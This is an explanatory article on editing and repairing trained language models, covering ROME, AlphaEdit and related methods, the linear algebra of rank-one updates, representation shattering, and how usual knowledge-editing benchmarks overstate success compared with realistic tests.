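# Whether a repaired learned system remains the same system, and how to verify repairs

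## What does it mean to repair a learned model?

Repairing a learned model means changing a trained neural network so that it stops making a particular mistake but otherwise behaves as before. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. A language model may name a former president as the current one, an image classifier may miss cars in poor light, and a chatbot may repeat private data from its training text. Retraining a large model from scratch for each fault would cost far too much, so developers change the existing model.

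### Weights, activations and representations

A network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, and passes the result to the next layer. A training program sets the weights by feeding in an example, measuring how far the output is from the right one, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this a very large number of times. Large models have billions of weights. The weights and the architecture (the plan of the layers and their connections) determine what the model computes. After training, the weights stay the same until somebody changes them.

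An activation is a value that the network computes while processing one input, and it lasts only as long as that computation. Most chatbots run on a type of network called a transformer, which first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer revises that vector in two steps. An attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects one of these tokens as the next in the reply, then repeats the computation on the longer text.

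A representation is the pattern of activations by which a model encodes an entity or a concept. The representations of related concepts can together form a shape. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) plots Llama-3.1-405B's representations of the months in two dimensions, where they form a ring, and the days of the week form another. These rings emerged from training on text in which January follows December and Monday follows Sunday, without any engineer designing them.

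### Why there is no faulty line of code

A programmer who tracks down a bug in ordinary software can usually point to the lines that cause it. The closest equivalent to a line of code in a neural network is a weight or a neuron (one unit of a layer, which outputs a single number). But each neuron usually connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). A weight that contributes to a wrong answer therefore probably contributes to many right ones. A network also has source code, but that code only runs the training and the arithmetic, and it can be free of bugs while the model makes mistakes. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of repair on these grounds: program repair modifies source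 code, and model repair adjusts weights.

What counts as a fault is also less clear than in ordinary software. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) assumes that a network built from labelled data will never pass every test. On that assumption, one wrong output does not show that the network is broken. In practice, developers define the fault by choosing a set of inputs on which they want different outputs.

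Still, some of what a network does can be located. OpenAI trained small language models with the vast majority of their weights forced to zero, and in one of them found a circuit that closes a Python string with the matching quotation mark. The circuit uses two MLP neurons and a little attention. Deleting its few connections makes the model fail at the task, and the circuit still works without the rest of the model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced the recall of 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an ordinary, densely connected model. They found that MLPs in the middle layers matter most, as the model processes the last token of the subject's name. But OpenAI's sparse models are much smaller than commercial ones, and the part of a model that helps recall one fact may also help recall many others.

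### The kinds of intervention

An intervention is any deliberate change to a model's weights or activations. Only some interventions are repairs, since researchers often intervene just to find out how a model works. The main kinds differ in how long they last and in what happens to the old weights.

| Intervention | What it changes | Does the change last? | Do the old weights survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
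| Ablation, patching, steering | Activations during a run | Only while somebody applies it | Yes |
| Weight edit | Selected weights, sometimes in a single layer | Yes | Only in a saved copy |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | Yes | Only in a saved copy |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | A small set of added weights | While the adapter is attached | Yes, unless developers merge the adapter in |
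| Unlearning | Usually the weights, by further training | Yes | Only in a saved copy |
| Rollback | The whole set of weights, by exchange for an earlier set | Yes | The earlier set returns; the later one needs its own copy |

Ablation means switching off a part of the network. Researchers overwrite its activation with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with the value from a run on some other text. Zeros and averages can put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. According to *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), many researchers take the value from another run for this reason.

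Activation patching uses the same trick to locate information. In the example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and one token position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that single activation contained enough information to change the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar experiment on the model Claude, which was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced the internal concept of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

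Steering puts such interventions to practical use. On every run, an operator pushes the activations in a chosen direction, for instance towards more truthful answers. Steering never updates the weights, as *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) notes, so the model behaves exactly as it did before once the operator stops. This makes steering easy to undo but inconvenient for anyone who wants to ship a fixed product. *Steer2Edit* (2026) therefore presents a method for converting a steering direction into weight changes, so that the edited model runs without extra machinery. *SALVE* (2025) also argues for permanent edits where users need a fixed model state that they can verify.

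A knowledge edit changes a model's weights to replace one stored fact with another. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, does this by changing one matrix in one MLP. In fine-tuning, which is less targeted, developers continue training the model on examples chosen to correct the fault. Repair methods from software engineering fall between the two, adjusting a single layer or searching for a few faulty neurons. One of them, NeuRecover, searches the model's saved training history for a point when it still got a now-failing item right, then compares the past and present weights to find which ones to change.

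Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), described in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), developers freeze the original weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then computes Wx + b + BAx, where x is its input and b is a constant. Removing BAx restores the base model, and *SLIM* (2024) mentions this as the intuitive way to recover abilities that fine-tuning has impaired.

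Unlearning removes the influence of part of the training data, called the forget set, from a model. The remaining data is the retain set. Exact unlearning yields the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced, and the sure way to get it is to retrain. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls that computationally intractable for large language models, so developers settle for approximate unlearning. *Position* (2026) defends a definition under which the resulting model must be indistinguishable from the retrained one to within a stated distance, which excludes a model that has only stopped giving certain answers.

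Suppose the forget set contains a news article, but a model trained without it would still answer questions about the event because other articles cover it. Under this standard, correct unlearning leaves those answers unchanged. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes the word "untraining" for removing the influence of training data, to distinguish it from removing knowledge, which is often what people want.

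Rollback replaces the current model with a saved earlier copy. It is one form of restoration, the general term for bringing a changed or damaged model back towards an earlier state. Rollback does not require understanding the fault, but it discards everything useful that the model has gained since the copy was saved, and it does not help if the copy already had the fault.

### Is the fault gone, and is everything else as it was?

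*PRUNE* (2025) defines a repair by two objectives. The repaired model should give the correct output on every input in the faulty set, and it should keep performing well on the remaining data. These objectives need separate evidence because testers can check every input in the faulty set but can only sample the remaining data, which stands for every other input the model may ever receive.

You et al. use a definition of model fixing that covers only the faulty set, but their experiments show why it should also cover the model's other properties. They compared 16 repair methods and found that none was best at fixing faults while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and backward compatibility. Backward compatibility concerns negative flips, which are test items that the old model answered correctly and the repaired model gets wrong. A doctor who has learned which cases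 a diagnostic system handles reliably may miss new errors in those cases, even if the system has become more accurate overall.

With knowledge edits, it can be unclear what belongs to the fault and what belongs to "everything else." Nishi and colleagues imagine changing the winner of a 1998 basketball award from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. Should the edited model still place Jordan's team in that year's finals? Should it place Miller on that team? Some other answers should change with the edit and some should not, but nobody has a settled rule for deciding which.

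### The three tests of a knowledge edit

Researchers have agreed on three tests. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) uses the example of an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome.

- **Reliability**, also called efficacy: given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the edited model answers "Rome".
- **Generality**, also called generalization: given other wordings, such as "The location of the Eiffel Tower is", it still answers "Rome".
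- **Locality**, also called specificity: the Louvre is still in Paris.

Recent work such as *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) and *ROSE* (2026), which edits models that handle images as well as text, keeps all three. Both measure locality by whether the edited model gives the same answer to an unrelated question as the unedited model, even if that answer was wrong. Meng and colleagues instead count a success when the true answer remains more probable than the newly inserted one.

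An edit can pass one of these tests and fail another. On GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning installed the new fact in 100% of cases and carried it over to 87.9% of paraphrases. But on questions about neighbouring subjects, the true answer remained more probable than the new one in only 40.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before any edit. Fine-tuning with a cap on how far any weight could move raised that figure to 70.3%, but the new fact carried over to only 48.7% of paraphrases. ROME installed the fact in 100% of cases, carried it over to 96.4% of paraphrases, and kept the true answer ahead on 75.4% of neighbouring questions.

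The measured damage depends heavily on which unrelated questions the testers choose. On an older test set that draws them from a wide range of facts, the same plain fine-tuning of the same model lowered accuracy on unrelated facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%. The drop was small because the damage was mostly to facts close to the edited one, which those questions seldom covered.

How editing methods rank also depends on the scoring rule. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared four methods on GPT-J. MEMIT, a successor to ROME for editing large numbers of facts, ranked first when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, but last when each token of the new answer had to be the model's top choice. An edit can pass the first test and fail the second if it makes "Rome" more probable than "Paris" but another word is still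 more probable than both.

### Three senses of "the same model"

All these tests compare a changed model with a reference model, a version kept unchanged as the standard. People call two models "the same" in three senses. The models may have the same architecture and identical weights. They may match in behaviour, meaning that their outputs differ by no more than an equivalence margin, the largest difference that testers agree in advance to tolerate. Or they may share an unbroken history, meaning that the later model came from the earlier one through a series of changes, each applied to the result of the one before.

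Two models with identical weights behave identically if they run under the same conditions. Otherwise, a match in weights, behaviour or history does not guarantee a match in the others. Suppose a developer saves a copy of a model on Monday, edits the model on Tuesday so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and on Wednesday fine-tunes it until it answers "Paris" again and passes every test within the margin. Wednesday's model has an unbroken history from Monday's and matches it in behaviour, but its weights are different. The saved copy has exactly Monday's weights, but it did not go through the edit or the fine-tuning.

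A model can regain much of its original behaviour while most of an edit to its weights remains in place. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports on fine-tuning models that had a steering direction written into their weights. Much of the original behaviour returned in some cases, but fine-tuning did not reverse more than 0.79% of the weight edit in any condition tested.

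## Why does a small change to the weights disturb what it was meant to leave alone?

ROME changes one matrix in one layer, which is enough to alter answers about subjects the edit was not meant to affect. The matrix does not store each fact in separate weights. The layer applies the same matrix to every token, so a change made for one subject also affects others, by an amount that fairly simple algebra can predict.

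### An MLP layer as a memory

An MLP in a transformer multiplies each token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Meng and colleagues treat this last step as a lookup. The vector that enters W is the key, k, which identifies the subject. The vector that leaves it is the value, v = Wk, which holds what the layer contributes about that subject. (These are different from the keys and values in attention.) After "The Eiffel Tower", for example, the value may contain whatever later leads the model to answer "Paris".

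One matrix W can hold many such pairs. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and their values are the corresponding columns of V, a perfect memory would satisfy WK = V. This is usually impossible when there are more pairs than entries in a key, and the best W is then the one that minimizes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². It is a hypothesis that a trained layer works like such a memory, and Meng and colleagues tested it by using it to write new facts into the model.

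To write a fact, they need a new key-value pair, k* and v*. For k*, they put 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name, run the model on each, and average the keys at the last token of the name. For v*, they optimise a vector so that, when it replaces the layer's normal output, the model completes the prompt with the new answer. The optimisation also penalises any change in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

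That penalty matters a lot because the key identifies the subject, not the question. Each token in a transformer draws only on the tokens before it, so when a sentence opens with "The Eiffel Tower", nothing yet indicates whether the model will have to supply the location, the height or the architect. This layer therefore retrieves everything it has stored about the tower with one key, and a new value replaces all of it at once. The optimiser has to find a value that changes the location and keeps the rest, but the penalty checks the rest only by how the model continues one short phrase.

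### Deriving the ROME update

The new matrix, Ŵ, should return v* for k* exactly, and otherwise keep the error on the old pairs as small as possible. This is least squares with a constraint. The old matrix minimises the error without the constraint, so it satisfies

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places. Lagrange's method for handling a constraint adds one term to the equation for the new matrix:

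ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ

Here Λ is a vector not yet known. Subtract the old equation from the new one and write C for KKᵀ. This leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The requirement Ŵk* = v* then fixes Λ, and the whole update is

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The term v* − Wk* is the residual, the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer returns now. C summarises how strongly the old keys use each direction, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Meng and colleagues estimate C once, from a sample of Wikipedia text. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that the edited layer returns exactly v* for k*. The numerator is a column times a row, which gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. Such a matrix is called rank-one, hence the name ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing.

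Now put some other key k through the new matrix. Its value changes by

(v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The factor after the multiplication sign measures how much k overlaps with k*. It equals 1 for k* itself and zero only for keys at right angles to C⁻¹k*, so the output for every other key moves along the same line as the output for k*. C reduces the damage, because C⁻¹ turns the update away from directions that many old keys share. This can keep the total error on the old pairs small, but some individual pairs may still shift a good deal.

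### An example in two dimensions

Suppose keys and values have two entries each, and W and C are both the identity matrix. The layer then returns every key unchanged, and no direction is more common than another. The editor wants the key k* = (1, 0) to return v* = (0, 1).

The residual is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The update is this column multiplied by the row (1, 0), so it changes each key's output by the key's first entry times (−1, 1). The edited key's output becomes (0, 1), as intended. The output for the key (0, 1) doesn't change, because its first entry is zero. But the key (0.8, 0.6), which belongs to an unrelated subject the editor never mentioned, has its output changed by 0.8 × (−1, 1), from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4). This change is 80% as large as the edited key's because the two keys overlap by 0.8.

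A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and a language model stores facts about far more subjects than its keys have dimensions. The subjects' keys therefore can't all be at right angles, which would avoid the problem. Instead, networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Nishi and colleagues name superposition, together with the sharing of weights between facts, as a reason why edits disturb unrelated knowledge. They draw this from earlier research and did not measure it themselves, but it fits the algebra. Training adjusts all the weights together, so it can find an arrangement in which the overlaps do little harm, whereas an edit is made afterwards without adjusting the rest of the model to fit.

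### Protecting a list of keys

Because the overlap causes the damage, an obvious remedy is to forbid updates that overlap with the keys one wants to protect. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. It argues that earlier methods trade the error on new facts against the error on old ones and give the new facts too much weight. AlphaEdit removes this trade-off by collecting the protected keys in a matrix K₀ and restricting the update to the null space of K₀, meaning that the update gives exactly zero when it multiplies any of those keys. The layer therefore returns the same value as before for each protected key, however large the update is.

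In the two-dimensional example, suppose the editor protects the key (0.8, 0.6). The update is still the column (−1, 1) times a row. The row's dot product must be 1 with the edited key (1, 0) and 0 with the protected key, so the row must be (1, −1.33). The output for the protected key stays the same, but the output for the key (0, 1), which plain ROME did not change, becomes (1.33, −0.33).

| | Before the edit | After ROME | After the edit that protects (0.8, 0.6) |
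|---|---|---|---|
| Value for (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Value for (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Value for (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.33, −0.33) |
| Norm of the update | – | 1.41 | 2.36 |

The norm in the last row measures the update's size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It grew because the update can use only the part of k* at right angles to the protected key. That part has length 0.6, so the norm rose from 1.41 to 1.41/0.6, or 2.36. If the protected key had overlapped with k* by 0.99 instead of 0.8, the update would have needed to be about seven times its original size. If k* were a combination of protected keys, no permitted update could insert the new fact.

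So protecting the inputs on a list can disturb inputs that are not on it. The two-dimensional example exaggerates this effect, because protecting one key leaves only one direction free. Real keys have thousands of entries, so the disturbance can spread more thinly. The example also requires an exact fit, whereas Fang and colleagues penalize the size of the update, so their method may stop short of v* instead of making a very large change.

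ROME and AlphaEdit both limit changes along directions that old keys use. ROME penalizes these changes, while AlphaEdit prevents them entirely. As the direction (0.8, 0.6) becomes more common in C, the ROME update in this example approaches the protected update in the table.

In practice, the prohibition is a little less strict than in the theorem. Nobody has a full list of what a model knows, so Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. This gives far more keys than there are dimensions, which may leave no direction completely free. The method therefore computes how strongly the keys use each direction (the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ) and counts a direction as free if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. The keys can still have a small component along these directions, and an edit can disturb that component.

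AlphaEdit does much less damage to other facts than its predecessors, but it still does some. Fang and colleagues tested it on LLaMA3 8B using CounterFact, a test set of deliberately false statements with questions about neighbouring subjects. Before any edits, the model passed 89.48% of the neighbourhood checks. After 2,000 edits, it passed 67.88% with AlphaEdit, 51.56% with MEMIT and 49.44% with ROME. AlphaEdit's drop of more than 20 points does not contradict the proof, which covers only the keys in K₀. The neighbouring subjects were chosen for their closeness to the edited ones, and the keys for most of them are probably not in K₀.

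Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced these figures in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They reran the original code and obtained 68.96% on the same neighbourhood test. They could not reproduce one other score, which measures whether longer generated text fits the new fact. They obtained 3.44, where the original reports 32.40, and left the discrepancy unresolved.

They also point out that the algebra assumes the editor has found the right key. If the method reads the key from the wrong token or module, the guarantee protects the wrong directions. Meng and colleagues had already found such cases in their tracing experiments. When GPT-2 XL recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive lookup happens at the word "Windows", and the last token of the name, where ROME takes its key, matters little.

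### Representation shattering

The algebra so far concerns one layer and treats each fact as a separate pair. But models also arrange related concepts in shapes, such as the ring of months, and use the arrangement to answer questions. Nishi and colleagues studied how an edit affects such a shape in a model simple enough that they knew every fact it should contain.

Their artificial world has 2,048 entities, which are just numbers. Three random shuffles arrange them in three separate circles, or cyclic orders. In each circle the model has to learn eight relations: which entity stands one to four places away, clockwise and anticlockwise. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these relations. It recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts, depending on the circle. It did nearly as well on facts missing from its training data that it could infer by reversing a known relation,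 and it got 79% to 94% right when it had to chain two relations. So it had learned more than a list of facts, and its representations of the entities formed rings.

The entities are deliberately arranged in circles so that changing one fact alone contradicts others. If a new entity now stands next to entity 1, the entity two places away should change too, and so should the answers in the opposite direction.

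Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to edit single facts in one circle. The editing method received facts from the second circle as knowledge to preserve, and they kept the third for testing. Some edits were corrective, replacing an answer that the model had got wrong. Others were counterfactual, replacing a right answer with a wrong one that stood one to four places further along the circle. For each edited model they measured accuracy and also how far the representations had moved:

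R(D*) = ‖D* − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

D₀ is a table of the distance between the representations of each pair of entities in the unedited model, and D* is the same table for the edited model. The bars denote the same norm as before. R is zero if all the distances are unchanged, and it grows as the representations move relative to one another.

| Edit with ROME | Recall in the edited circle | Recall in the circle to preserve | Recall in the test circle | R(D*) |
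|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | −22.0 points | −22.6 | −21.8 | – |
| Counterfactual, distance 1 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Counterfactual, distance 2 | −67.0 | −66.7 | −67.0 | 21 to 22 |
| Counterfactual, distance 3 | −77.1 | −75.5 | −76.1 | 25 to 27 |
| Counterfactual, distance 4 | −77.9 | −75.4 | −77.9 | 27 to 29 |

On average, correcting one mistake made the model lose more than a fifth of its knowledge. The three circles were affected almost equally, although their only connection is that the same model stores them. Specifying which facts ROME should preserve made hardly any difference.

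A true correction did more harm than a falsehood at distance 1, probably because the model's mistakes were not always one place off, so the corrective edits had to move some entities much further. The damage from these edits varied widely. The ring was still recognisable in the edited models that kept most of their accuracy, but had collapsed in those that lost most. Across these edits, a straight line relating R to lost accuracy fits with r² = 0.905, so differences in distortion account for about 90% of the differences in accuracy. Nishi and colleagues call the collapse representation shattering. They hypothesise that an edit deforms the shape to fit the new fact in, and deforms it more the further the new answer lies from the old one.

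A more distant answer may need a larger residual in the ROME formula, meaning a new value further from the current one, and a larger residual also shifts the layer's output more for every overlapping key. This is not the whole explanation, because side effects in the edited layer grow only in proportion to the residual, while the accuracy loss jumped from under 2 points to 67 between distances 1 and 2. Either the optimiser that picks v* suddenly produced a much larger change, or the later parts of the network amplified a moderate one.

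R is also a flawed measure of shape, because if an edit doubled every distance, the ring would be just as round as before, yet R would equal 1. Within one editing method, distortion tracks damage closely, but comparing methods suggests that this kind of flaw matters. At distance 4, AlphaEdit produced an R of 7 to 8, about a quarter of ROME's, but its accuracy loss was still 54 to 66 points, compared with 75 to 78 for ROME.

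AlphaEdit did limit the harm from corrective edits to under 4 points in the test circle, compared with almost 22 for ROME. The small model may leave AlphaEdit little room for larger changes. Its vectors have only 24 numbers, so at most 24 of its 2,048 entities could have representations at right angles to one another.

### From the small model to language models

Nishi and colleagues ran a similar test on a real language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the months of the year. They edited its answers to prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of", replacing the correct answer, September, with August, July or June, which are one, two and three months too early. Each run used MEMIT to apply 36 such edits in batches of four. The ring of months lost more of its shape as the distance between the new answer and the correct one grew. Scores on MMLU-Redux, a set of reasoning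 questions mostly unrelated to the calendar, also fell gradually with this distance. The ring broke up in the same way in Mamba 2.8B, a non-transformer language model.

Nishi and colleagues also edited GPT-2 XL to move each of 25 European cities to a different country, once to the country nearest in the model's representations and once to the furthest. The further move gave an R about 15% higher on average. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the effect is tiny compared with the circles, where R rose fifteenfold between distances 1 and 4. The representations of the cities and countries also had no clear shape before the edits, although the factual relations between them would form a tree. It is still unknown how much real knowledge is arranged in clear shapes such as rings, and the hypothesis is easiest to test in the cases where it is most likely to hold.

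Nishi and colleagues regard the edit distance as a rough way of intervening on the geometry. They consider their results compelling evidence that shattering causes the loss of accuracy, but they do not claim a formal proof, and they note that larger models may behave in ways that their simple task does not capture. Another difficulty is that a longer edit distance may both bend the shape more and require a larger update. The larger update could do harm in any layer with overlapping keys, whether or not the keys form a ring. Comparing edits with the same norm but different distances would help to separate the two effects.

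### Limiting the direction or the size of updates

Most proposed remedies follow one of these two explanations. Some restrict the directions in which an edit can change the weights, and others restrict the size of the change. Both matter more with repeated edits, because each edit starts with the disturbances left by earlier ones.

AlphaEdit restricts edits to the free directions, and for a sequence of edits it adds a term that penalises disturbing the facts written earlier. But it computes the free directions once, from the original K₀, and their number is finite, so each new batch has to share them with all the earlier ones. Fang and colleagues evaluated the method on up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000, testing after every thousand, and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. They conclude that the protection is real but limited.

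The advantage also depends on the model. Suresh and Hariharan tried AlphaEdit on newer and smaller models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma families and got uneven results. In Llama 3.2 1B, 2,000 edits lowered the neighbourhood score from 85.12% to 59.97%. Suresh and Hariharan attribute the uneven results to assumptions that this family of editing methods makes about layer structure. Phi-3, for example, combines matrices that the original models keep separate.

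In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025), Liu, Gu and colleagues protect directions in the weights instead of a list of keys. They scale each row of a weight matrix to length one, so the rows become points on a sphere. Then they compute an energy that is low when the points are spread out and high when they crowd together. They tested six editing methods in a run of 5,000 edits on LLaMA3 8B. Most collapsed well before 3,000 edits, and each fall in performance came with a sharp swing in the energy. AlphaEdit lasted longest and kept the energy steadiest.

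A theorem supports this by showing that the change in the layer's output on old knowledge is at least (ΔE/c)², where ΔE is the change in energy and c is a constant that depends on the original weights. A large change in energy therefore implies damage, but the bound alone does not show that a small change is harmless. The proof also assumes that the input keys are all at right angles to one another. In a real model they are not, because of superposition, so the correlation in the experiments is probably better support for the method than the theorem is.

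The method, SPHERE, finds the directions along which the rows of the original matrix vary most, and removes or weakens any part of an update that lies along them. It needs no list of facts and can run on top of other methods. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues combined it with AlphaEdit and made 15,000 edits to LLaMA3 8B in batches of 100. The edited model gave the new answer to 52.89% of the CounterFact prompts, compared with 4.37% for AlphaEdit alone. They report that the model kept its original scores on four general tasks, including school mathematics and yes-or-no questions. With Qwen2.5 7B they stopped at 5,000 edits, because further edits made the model collapse severely with every method.

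Even so, accuracy on facts neighbouring the edited ones fell sharply. The unedited LLaMA3 answered 18.09% of CounterFact's neighbourhood questions correctly, under strict scoring that requires the right answer to be the model's top choice. After 15,000 edits with SPHERE, this dropped to 5.01%. That is better than AlphaEdit's 0.57%, but more than two thirds of the correct answers were lost. On ZsRE, another test set, accuracy on unrelated questions rose from 38.02% to 45.40%. This is also a side effect, even though it raises the score, because locality means unchanged answers.

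*Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the size of the change to the weights. In its experiments, repeated edits to GPT-2 XL increased the norm of the edited matrix, measured using absolute values, by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the norm by at most 0.27% in the layers examined. When Xu, Ma and colleagues weakened the edits by setting some columns of the update to zero, the representations of unrelated text moved back towards those of the original model.

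Their remedy is to write each new fact with fewer numbers. They score every entry of v* by its size and by how strongly it affects the new answer, set the low-scoring entries to zero, and retrain the others under a penalty that keeps them small. On GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3 8B, this preserved over 70% of the model's general abilities, measured on tasks such as summarising and answering questions. The abilities still declined after many edits, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of noise that each compressed edit still adds.

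A steady norm is a weak guarantee, because a matrix can change a great deal while its norm stays the same if some entries grow as others shrink. Fine-tuning barely changed the norm in this experiment, yet in tests by Meng and colleagues, plain fine-tuning of the same model badly damaged facts close to the edited one. Whether a change does damage depends on both its size and its direction relative to the keys in use.

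Nishi and colleagues suspect that better constraints will not be enough. They think the fragility comes from the compressed, entangled way models store facts, and they suggest rethinking the approach of locating a fact and overwriting it. One alternative they mention is retrieval, where the model looks up the current fact in an external document when asked. A developer can then correct the document and leave the matrix unchanged.

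## What can a model lose while its test scores stay the same?

Changing the scoring rule moved MEMIT from first place to last in the comparison by Pohl and colleagues. The usual rules may not match what a user of the edited model would see. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that language models had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers, and asked the questions again the way researchers normally test question answering. Earlier papers report that about 96% of single edits succeed, but Yang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 38.5% across six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat.

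### How the usual scoring inflates success

Yang and colleagues' test set, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three established question-answering collections. It is somewhat harder than the older test sets, but that explains little of the gap in scores. When they scored the same edits both ways, average reliability fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, the sets that editing papers normally use.

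The two procedures differ in four respects.

| | Usual test of an edit | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question, worded as in the edit | The question with a task instruction in front |
| Generation | The tester supplies the correct tokens so far before each new one | The model continues from its own tokens |
| End of the answer | At the length of the correct answer | At a natural stop, such as a full stop |
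| Scoring | Share of tokens that match | Another language model judges whether the answer is right |

Supplying the correct tokens is called teacher forcing. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the edited model starts with "Albert". It loses credit for that word, but the tester then replaces it with "Wilhelm", and the model may well continue with "Conrad Röntgen". It would then score about two thirds for an answer it would not have given by itself.

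The usual test cuts a model's answer to the length of the correct one, so it misses a different kind of error, in the text that follows. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Röntgen's full name and then kept repeating it. Another should have answered "April 1st" but wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The test counts both answers as perfect because their first few tokens are correct.

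Yang and colleagues measured these effects on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 of their questions. The table shows three of the methods. FT-M fine-tunes the model only on the tokens of the new answer. GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the edits separately, then uses them when an activation resembles a stored one.

| Scoring (each row adds one change) | FT-M | ROME | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
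| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Task instruction in front | 93.7% | 93.0% | 41.2% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 3.6% |
| A judge decides whether the answer is right | 75.1% | 78.3% | 0.3% |
| Answer runs to a natural stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 0.0% |

The last step lowers the scores of FT-M and ROME by more than 20 points each. Part of that drop arguably occurs because the models fail to stop, since a model that repeats Röntgen's name has at least learned the name. A developer could trim such answers automatically, but trimming would not help with April 1st unless the developer already knew where the right answer ended.

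Many current models also reason before they answer, and some edits fail when they do. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) edited Qwen3-32B with realistic updates, such as a company's new chief executive. After editing with ROME, the model gave the new fact in 90.3% of cases when it answered at once, but in 5.3% when it reasoned step by step first. With AlphaEdit, the rate fell from 96.5% to 17.5%.

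### A thousand edits in a row

Those figures are for single edits or one batch of edits. Corrections to a model in use arrive over time, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 successive edits to each of three models. They report an average reliability of 40.5% for FT-M and 9.3% for all the other methods. The 9.3% seems to be a slip, because their results average 9.3% only with FT-M included and about 2.8% without it. Apart from FT-M, only WISE, which stores edits in a side memory, ever exceeded 2.2%, and its best result was 19.5%.

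The edits also interfered with one another. In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 100 facts into Llama-3-8B in five batches. The model recalled the first batch well at first but lost much of it as later batches were added, and it recalled the later batches less well even right after they were inserted. MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch, whereas FT-M did best with one edit at a time. Neither method reached 30% after 1,000 edits at any batch size tested.

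Answers to unrelated questions also changed. Locality, the share of those answers that stayed the same, averaged 21.3%, or about 4% without GRACE, which scored 100%. But GRACE gave the new answer to only about 2% of the edited questions, and an unedited model would also score 100% on locality.

High locality can therefore mean that an edit reached very little. In *UNIEDIT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested single edits with reworded questions and questions that take several steps to answer from the new fact. Llama 3.1 got 51.8% of these right before editing and 51.4% after editing with ROME. Locality was 95.1%, but on average the edits brought no benefit beyond their own prompts.

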